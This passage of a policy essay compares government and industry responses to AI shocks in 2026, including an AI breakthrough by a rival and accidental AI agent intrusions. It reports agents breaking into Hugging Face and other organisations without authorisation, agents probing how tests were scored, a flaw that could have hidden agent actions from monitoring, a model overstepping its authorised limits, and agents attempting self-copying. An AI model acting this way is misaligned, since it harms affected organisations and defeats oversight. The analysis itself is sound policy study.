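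Washington's reaction to the new models is easier to trace. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine the most advanced models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), reads the order as a response to the cybersecurity risks of such models. His administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. An advance by an American company did not weaken the United States' position against China, so officials were left to worry about the danger. Like China's test in 1964, the order suggests that one event can be a relative loss to one government and a hazard to another.

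### The intrusions of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. It found on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation from one another. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

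On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

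These events were accidents, because the systems escaped control and nobody at either company intended the intrusions. They did much less damage than Chernobyl. Nobody is known to have died, and no foreign population suffered anything like the fallout Chernobyl left on British and Scandinavian farms. But the cause was clear within days, and the companies supplied most of the evidence, whereas the truth about Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk took a decade or more to come out.

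### The laboratories pause

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepared its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

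A second and wider stop came after 20 September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet because the company had misconfigured its systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and much of its internal use of them. During the pause, it tightened its network restrictions, used teams of agents to look for ways out, and closed the several they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

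OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had begun to release that month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. It had planned to release Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

All this was restraint under the definition used here, and it happened much faster than any government's restraint after Bravo or Chernobyl. But it was brief, with the September pause lasting about 3 per cent of a year. OpenAI stopped to make repairs and resumed when it considered them done, as firms that are pacing would in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It is hard to know when safety has caught up. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have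 let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

Amodei wanted longer-lasting measures. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate worldwide. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" supported the same cause. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a competing laboratory, wrote that Amodei was right.

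Both companies made a promise about inspection, but coordination on speed remained a proposal. Inspection does not slow anyone by itself, though it may make a slower pace easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

By December Amodei had published another essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. The Free Press Journal reports that he and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. If the companies did slow down, the restraint outlasted the announced pauses. The evidence is the word of two executives who each have an interest in looking responsible, and neither company publishes a measure of development speed that outsiders could check.

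### Washington asks for audits

Trump declined to slow the industry. On 26 September, the day after he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, announced cooperation on AI incidents, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Three days later, he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

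*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models in training and in use, so that they do not enter computer systems in unintended ways or help with chemical and biological threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks the monitoring independently. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism.

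The accord's first layer describes almost exactly what had gone wrong in July, so the intrusions likely shaped the text. The accord counts as safety cooperation because competing companies accepted the same standards without any limit on what they may build. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by that January date. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the accord's main provisions had not yet begun.

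Other parts of the government were harsher. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) writes in *Scoop* that the demands cover security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

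Axios reported in September that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Baker Botts links the growing pressure from federal agencies to that attack, but the incidents probably widened an existing inquiry. Consumer law also limits what the investigation can achieve, because the FTC can punish a company for misleading its customers but has no general power to set the speed of research.

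The nearest American equivalent to the 1986 notification treaty is a domestic rule that every AI company must report incidents immediately and fix them. The "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that Trump created in early October 2026, announced the rule within days of its creation, after an incident involving Anthropic and government computer systems. The force is also charged with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to its founding announcement, as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Its report on risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, in early February 2027.

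Some members of Congress wanted much more. In November, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. The president's position had barely moved. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for *The Epoch Times*, states that after his November meeting with Xi he accepted "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". It also reports that on 30 September, one day after the accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new military command to expand the use of AI and drones.

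### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On Sunday 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. Five days later the two presidents' teams announced an agreement to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to have a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the texts issued by the White House and the Chinese State Council, which match almost word for word. The Americans called the subject SI, the Chinese called it AI, and the next exchange was to take place "by" November in one text and "in" November in the other.

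That took ten weeks from the first public news of the attack on Hugging Face, half the time governments took to adopt the conventions after Chernobyl. But the September texts are much less detailed. They do not define an incident, whereas the 1986 notification convention lists what a government must report and to whom. Two months later, the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, and its scope and workings remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

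Bessent gave the fullest account of American hopes in a speech on 10 November. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human command. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

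Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The agreement would extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike a channel for warnings, such a rule would limit how each side could use the technology. It would be a mild form of restraint if the governments wrote it down and found a way to check compliance.

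It is less clear what happened to the exchange promised for November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set it for 27 November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as set for that month and suggested that it cover what developers should have to do before they release a system. No account of a meeting on the 27th seems to have appeared by early December. The Free Press Journal then described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear, and noted that Bessent and his counterpart, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the two sides still needed to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents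 they must report.

Meanwhile, the competition continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. In the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero warned of a spiral of further controls.

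### The responses side by side

The table groups the main responses by the kind of shock that came before them, though that shock did not always cause them. Some responses are not racing, restraint or safety cooperation, and these have their own labels.

| Shock | Response | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | OpenAI promises earlier releases, then publishes open models | Racing | Published in August 2025 |
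| The same | Stargate and the January executive order | Racing, but planned before | Continuing |
| The same | US licences for H20 chips | Hindering a rival | Relaxed after three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US scheme to examine models before release | Domestic oversight | Voluntary |
| The same | China speeds up work on an AI law | Unclear, no known link | No general law yet |
| Intrusions disclosed from July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | Restraint | OpenAI's training resumed on 1 October |
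| The same | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint | October release cancelled |
| The same | White House accord | Safety cooperation between companies | Auditors due by 31 December |
| The same | FTC inquiry and duty to report incidents | Domestic oversight | Inquiry under way |
| The same | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Safety cooperation | Agreed in principle, status unclear |
| The same | New US chip curbs, 16 November | Hindering a rival, probably for other reasons | China threatens countermeasures |

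At first sight, the cases in the table support the hypothesis. The only racing follows a revelation, while the restraint and safety cooperation follow accidents. OpenAI is the clearest comparison because, under the same chief executive, it promised to move faster after R1 and stopped training after the intrusions.

Governments fit the hypothesis less well. American policy favoured racing before R1 and still favoured it after the attack on Hugging Face. Frudd quotes Bessent in November: "We must stay ahead." The accident led to safety measures but did not change the pace of the race, just as the 1963 hotline did not change the pace of the nuclear arms race. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis but gives little support to the strong one, except inside two companies for a few weeks.

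### Other reasons for the responses

OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to pause training. A business will not buy agents that may break into its customers' systems, and every further intrusion adds to the risk of lawsuits. The companies that announced pauses were the ones whose own systems had caused the incidents. Liability and the need for repairs would explain that pattern even if the companies saw no danger shared with rivals. If companies had feared the technology in general, those with clean records should have slowed down too. Some may have done so, but companies seldom announce how fast they are training, so a slowdown elsewhere would be hard to detect.

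A company that has to slow down also gains if its rivals must do the same. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, and Gong said in Hong Kong that people with vested interests should not set the pace of AI. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but that motive explains the calls for industry-wide rules better than it explains the pauses, which delayed OpenAI whether or not other companies paused too.

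The meetings between Trump and Xi are a stronger rival explanation for the international agreement. They met in May, September and November 2026, and both governments needed results to announce at each summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade talks. It was the first only in that forum, because American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. A promise to talk and to warn each other is easy to agree on alongside tariffs and chips, and it might have appeared in the September texts even if OpenAI's agents had never left their intended environment.

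The agreement's content is some evidence that the intrusions mattered. Neither the Geneva meeting nor the statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 created a channel for incidents, but such a channel was central to the American proposal two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Most plausibly, the summit explains why there was an agreement, and the intrusions help explain why it was about incidents.

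The channel also lacked much of what had helped after Chernobyl in 1986. No international agency had both countries as members and draft rules on AI accidents ready. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, had published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025, but China is not a member. Beijing also had no grievance like the one Sweden and Britain had against Moscow. Based on the conditions drawn from earlier warning shots, one would have predicted roughly what happened, a vague promise.

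A third cause was fear of self-improving AI, meaning systems that design their successors with little human help. Amodei's September essay rested partly on his claim that this was starting to happen across the industry, and his later proposal for a speed limit applies to it directly. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of systems far more capable than they are. Both men's arguments concern the pace of progress and didn't depend on the intrusions, but the intrusions gave them an example. They also showed that a laboratory could lose track of its own agents for days, which is the weakness that would matter most if those agents were building the next model.

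Chinese specialists shared some of these concerns but drew a different conclusion. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about self-improvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned there that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao Wen, who sits on China's advisory committee on AI strategy, wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. But he opposed slowing the industry as a whole, saying, "Development is paramount." These positions leave room for a narrow agreement on the most dangerous systems, but very little for the general slowdown Amodei had in mind.

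### The intrusions as proof of capability

An accident in which software breaks into a well-defended company also shows what the software can do. The intrusions of 2026 were therefore mixed shocks, at least for anyone outside the companies concerned. Chinese officials reading OpenAI's reports could learn that American agents were hard to control and that hundreds of them could work together on a real attack. Similarly, OpenAI said in its account of its September repairs that its agents had found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used software. The company presented this as a reason to trust its improved defences, but an intelligence agency might be more interested in the agents' ability to find such flaws.

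Bessent openly argued for racing. In the CNBC interview, as Frudd quotes it, he said that any attack using AI came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". But the most notorious attack of the year had come from an American laboratory. Blaming Chinese models let Bessent treat the danger of AI attacks as a reason to go faster. In the same interview, he supported human control of military AI because, he said, it had "nothing to do with competition".

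The Chinese speakers in Hong Kong had an easier case to make because the companies that had lost control of their agents were American. A call by those companies for everyone to slow down could look to Beijing like a request to share the consequences of their mistakes. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

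At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", then told reporters, "whoever wins SI wins".

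## Which large AI shock is likelier to come first, and whether the order matters

Small AI shocks of both kinds have already happened. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later, but neither event changed national policy for long. It is still unclear whether a rival breakthrough or an accident will be the first to cause a lasting change.

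A shock counts as large if, within a year, it leads a major government to adopt a binding law, a treaty or a costly programme that it would not otherwise have adopted. This threshold depends partly on politics, so the same event could count as large under one president but not another. Some large shocks would be neither revelations nor accidents. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, the harm would be intentional, and the attack would not reveal what a rival country can build.

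### A narrow gap and frequent releases

A revelation may come first because American and Chinese developers are so close. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American forecasters were wrong by about four years about the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. If they misjudged Chinese AI progress by only seven months now, they could miss a Chinese lead.

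The gap is narrower still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of the best Chinese systems. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. But Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The lag therefore looks shorter when measured in months than in points, probably because the best score rises in jumps.

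Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 goes further, finding that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed" (as quoted in Business Today, 2026). It put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March and found that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, by contrast, every leading model since 2023 has been American. If respected measures can differ on who is ahead now, they may also differ on whether a breakthrough has happened, and politicians will be able to choose the measure that suits them.

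Chinese companies release models often, and public leaderboards rank them within days. In June 2026 a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, surprised Silicon Valley by seeming to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long unsupervised tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's best model at the top of a closely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

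These releases also show the weakness of the argument. Neither caused anything like the market panic over R1, although both models were much more capable. When companies release models every few months, each step is small and observers get used to it. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* suggests that a public moment "that changes global perception" is still missing. Doubts also remain about whether a Chinese model can take and hold first place on a major leaderboard. A large revelation may need a bigger jump in capability than public releases usually bring, or a use with obvious military value. It could equally come from an American system that alarms Beijing, as Claude Mythos might have done.

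### More agents and more incidents

The argument that an accident is likelier to come first is based on how many AI agents are in use and what they can now do. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months from greatly increasing cyber threats. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July showed that AI's cyber abilities can also cause harm that nobody intends.

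China faces the same problem as America. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that its companies have put significantly more resources into agents. A paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". The American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the closed environment used for a cybersecurity test. According to WIRED, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai has shown that agents will, with a little prompting, look for ways to copy themselves to other computers.

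Counts of past AI incidents do little to help forecast a large one. Stanford's report lists 362, according to Caixin Global (2026), but hardly any AI incident so far has come close to changing national policy. Surveys of experts tend to ask about catastrophes, but a smaller event could change policy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts surveyed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Chernobyl changed policy with far fewer deaths than that, and the experts' figure also includes deliberate harm.

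### What each side can hide

A shock affects policy only if people learn of it. Companies usually publicise new capabilities because customers will pay for them, but they have reason to keep quiet about accidents. The first shock the public learns of is therefore more likely to be a new capability than an accident, even if accidents happen just as often.

Governments may prefer to keep powerful models secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines what China might do with a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. In one scenario, the company Z.ai publishes the model, GLM 6, and can only wait to see who misuses it. Beijing then checks later models for cyber capabilities before release. In another, Beijing withholds the model from the public and shares it selectively. Washington might then learn of it only from spies or from an attack. By then, China's lead could be much longer, and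 the discovery more alarming, than if the company had published the model at once.

Some developers may have begun to withhold their best models. An unnamed source at a Chinese company said that some of the best models are no longer released openly, for safety reasons, according to *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. However, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors to a conference in Shanghai in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which relays their view, suggests that the consensus for openness may be less durable than they think.

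How well a company can hide an accident depends on whom it harms. A company can keep quiet about an agent that misbehaves on the company's own computers, but not easily about one that breaks into a foreign company. Outsiders may also miss signs of danger that nobody is hiding. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China has gone further with self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

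CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, used Chernobyl as a model for how haste and bad crisis management might lead to an AI disaster in China. The worst known incidents since then have happened at American companies. Chinese companies may be more careful or less advanced, or they may just have disclosed less.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much the answer depends on definitions. The rates in this calculation are made up, apart from one that comes from the expert survey. Suppose that large revelations arrive at a constant rate of a per year and large accidents at b per year, and that neither affects the other. The chance that no accident has happened by time t is e^(−bt). The chance that the first revelation falls in a short interval dt at time t is a·e^(−at) dt. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

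P(revelation first) = a / (a + b).

If large revelations come every two years on average (a = 0.5) and large accidents every four (b = 0.25), the chance that a revelation comes first is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The average wait for a large shock of either kind is 1/0.75 years, or 16 months.

| Assumption | Revelations per year | Accidents per year | Chance that a revelation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
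| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Only an accident with mass harm counts | 0.5 | 0.045 | 92% |
| Only a clear, lasting Chinese lead counts | 0.1 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Both of these stricter thresholds | 0.1 | 0.045 | 69% |
| Half of all revelations stay secret | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Half of all accidents stay secret | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% |

A constant yearly rate of 0.045 gives a 20 per cent chance over five years, as in the expert survey. That rate is probably too high for accidents alone, since the experts were also thinking of weapons. Changing the thresholds moves the answer from 29 to 92 per cent, even if everyone's beliefs about AI stay the same. Two forecasters who disagree about the order may therefore only be thinking of different events.

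The rates are probably not constant, because the number of agents in use is growing. If the accident rate starts at 0.25 a year and doubles every year while the revelation rate stays at 0.5 a year, the chance that a revelation comes first falls from 67 to about 50 per cent.

The assumption that the two kinds of shock are independent is also doubtful, because a company that is racing may skip safety tests. Suppose a large revelation doubles the accident rate from 0.25 to 0.5 a year. The chance that the revelation comes first stays at two thirds, since the formula covers only the time before the first large shock. But the chance of a large accident in the year after the revelation rises from 22 to 39 per cent. Smaller revelations can change the odds of which large shock comes first. If models like Kimi K3 speed up the race enough to double the accident rate before any large shock, the chance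 that a revelation comes first drops to 50 per cent.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that an accident is slightly more likely to come first. Chinese releases since R1 have mostly confirmed that China is a few months behind, while incidents involving AI agents have become more serious. The margin is small because governments seem to react more readily to a rival's breakthrough than to an accident. R1 probably hastened a binding chip export control that came within three months, even though it hurt nobody, whereas intrusions at more than 100 organisations led mainly to voluntary promises.

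### MIRI's criteria for a warning shot

Even if a large accident comes first, it may not lead to restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, has set out eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans. The table lists seven of them, with examples of how an event could fall short. The eighth is that a well-formed policy response already exists and has well-placed advocates. MIRI leaves this criterion out when it assesses particular events because it depends little on the event itself.

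| Criterion | What it requires | How an event could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Defenders use AI to repair power and water systems before anyone attacks them |
| Timely | It happens early enough for governments to act | A severe pandemic absorbs governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | The evidence is a classified military system that few people ever see |
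| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Armed robots come into use gradually, one war at a time |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Experts have predicted cyberattacks on infrastructure for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Nobody can establish whether AI helped to design a virus |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further development | AI looks like the best defence against the next attack |

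MIRI applied the seven criteria in the table to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It concluded that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. All three cases are weak on the backlash criterion, because these threats can also make people want more AI. A general who has seen AI speed up target selection wants more of it, and so does a health ministry that hopes to detect the next virus early.

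MIRI's examples also show that technical seriousness matters less than disruption to daily life. A 2015 cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked only the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States.

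An event that has to meet every criterion is likely to fail. If a large accident had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last six criteria in the table, it would have only a 26 per cent chance of meeting all six. In practice the criteria are correlated, since a horrifying event is also more likely to turn people against the technology. Some warnings also succeed without meeting every criterion. The hole in the ozone layer had grown for years and nobody could feel it, yet governments capped the gases responsible because industry could replace them cheaply.

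The three cases MIRI chose are mostly deliberate uses of AI. MIRI left for later work the systems that escape human control, so its doubts apply less directly to accidents like those in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and easy to attribute, but it injured nobody and most people never noticed any effect.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders, gives a further reason for doubt. It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from, so any clear disaster will almost certainly involve a much weaker system. AI companies could then blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping him, for example, they could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. The page also notes that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on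 experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible.

MIRI thinks accidents could still help people who want restraint. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who had prepared a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way. This is another example of Kingdon's policy window, and it implies that the outcome depends at least as much on what advocates have prepared as on the accident.

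### Learning from smaller accidents

Other people who work on AI safety expect more from small accidents, mainly because engineers could learn from them, rather than because of their political effects. After an air crash, investigators reconstruct the failure in detail, and manufacturers and airlines change what went wrong. These people think AI accidents could be useful in the same way, since laboratory research can anticipate only so much. Small failures may also be more likely than early writers assumed. Developers replace their models every few months, so a system with its own aims might act before it was ready. A system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others might also start a dangerous plan and fail partway through.

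MIRI's reply concerns what engineers can learn from an accident. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The 2026 intrusions fall somewhere between these two cases. METR could tell roughly what the agents had been trying to do, and OpenAI closed the routes by which agents could get out, but those repairs improved containment more than they improved the agents themselves.

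Researchers in both countries now speak of an AI "Chernobyl moment". Will Knight of WIRED, who attended a conference in Beijing in the summer of 2026, heard the phrase from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, who said almost everyone in AI agreed that the field did not need one. Knight guesses it would be either a financial crash caused by trading systems, an example Chinese researchers had raised with him, or a major international incident set off by an agent on a hacking spree. Both events would cross borders quickly, and this feature best separated Chernobyl from the reactor accidents that led to no treaty.

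MIRI fears that the reaction to an AI accident would be too weak, but some people in the industry fear the opposite. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist quoted in Futurism, compares the risk to the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, when a German airship burned in New Jersey and the world lost interest in airships. The comparison probably exaggerates what an accident could do to AI. Aeroplanes were about to take over the airships' routes, so passengers lost little when airships were abandoned, but companies that have built their work around AI have no such substitute.

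Public alarm can also rise without a disaster or a rival's breakthrough. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, published a resignation post, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). But the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had probably made readers more willing to believe him.

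### If a revelation comes first

A large revelation could create expectations that would be hard for a later accident to change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is in a middle range, each firm races or paces depending on what it expects the other to do. The model does not specify where those expectations come from, but a rival's breakthrough is a plausible source. If the breakthrough comes first and both firms start to race, a later accident that raises the hazard to a level within that range gives neither firm a reason to slow down alone. If the accident came before expectations had settled, it might lead both to pace. Outside that range, the order makes no difference. Habit may add to the effect, as it seemed to in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where players tended to stick with their opening moves.

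A race also gives people more reason to conceal accidents, as Macmillan did when he withheld the full report on Windscale. A laboratory that has just promised its government that it will catch up with a foreign rival will not want to announce that its agents are out of control. If it says nothing, the accident can't lead to cooperation, and other laboratories won't know to correct the same fault.

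The historical evidence that order matters is mixed. Chernobyl happened after almost four decades of nuclear rivalry, yet governments adopted two conventions within five months. R1 came before the intrusions of 2026, and OpenAI still paused. A rival's breakthrough that comes before an accident therefore does not rule out safety cooperation or a short pause. It is more likely to prevent lasting restraint, because by the time of the accident the race has created data centres, budgets and careers that depend on it.

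A revelation might even make a later agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union froze part of their missile forces in 1972, after Moscow had caught up. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, made a related argument in 2026 when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them too. Thorbecke, who reports the remark, thinks acceleration is the wrong answer for both countries. The formal models partly support her view, because in them the leader has the strongest reason to neglect safety when the follower is close behind. The two countries would have to get through that period before they could bargain as equals.

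### If an accident comes first

An accident that comes first could lead governments to set up channels that make a later revelation less frightening. If an unknown Chinese AI agent started probing American power companies in 2028, and the two governments already had a working line, Beijing could say that the probing was a mistake before Washington decided that the agent was a new weapon. This is the use Knight has in mind for such a line. Officials who had spent a year comparing safety tests would also be better at judging what a surprising new model could do.

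The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 gives only weak protection of this kind. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She adds that such a channel operates only after something has gone wrong, and she would like companies and researchers to exchange information directly. That is currently difficult. Knight met a Chinese researcher who had built a test of AI models' hacking skills and wanted American companies to take part, but restrictions stopped American researchers from working with him.

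New institutions may also form separately on each side. In July 2026 Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, and China launched WAICO, an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. None of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy. Asia Society describes it as a body for infrastructure and training in poorer countries, so it is not an obvious place to report an accident.

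The type of accident would affect what the United States and China could agree on. Asia Society expects proposals about loss of control to find little support in China, and thinks joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more promising. An escaped AI agent, the accident that most worries many American researchers, might therefore be a poor starting point for talks with Beijing. But Chinese policy may be shifting. A safety framework that China published in September 2026 warns of AI's "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about the possibility that AI could exceed human control.

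Even an accident that could prompt restraint might soon be followed by the revelation of a rival's breakthrough. At an illustrative rate of one large revelation every two years, the chance of one within five months, the time governments needed after Chernobyl, is 19 per cent. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 only three days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

An agreement to slow down, reached after an accident, could also make the later revelation of a rival's new system worse, because the system would look like proof of cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to cheating by racing permanently. An agreement only to share warnings carries less of this risk.

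### An accident blamed on a rival

The argument for hoping that an accident comes first assumes that people will recognise it as one. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent, told only to reduce electricity bills, shuts down part of Taiwan's grid during a military exercise. Taipei and Washington would have good reason to suspect an attack, and Beijing would deny one whether or not it had launched it. Taipei and Washington would believe they had seen a new Chinese weapon, so the accident would affect policy in the same way as the revelation of a rival's breakthrough. MIRI expects deliberate attacks during an international crisis to have the same effect, because people would be angry at the enemy and hardly at the technology.

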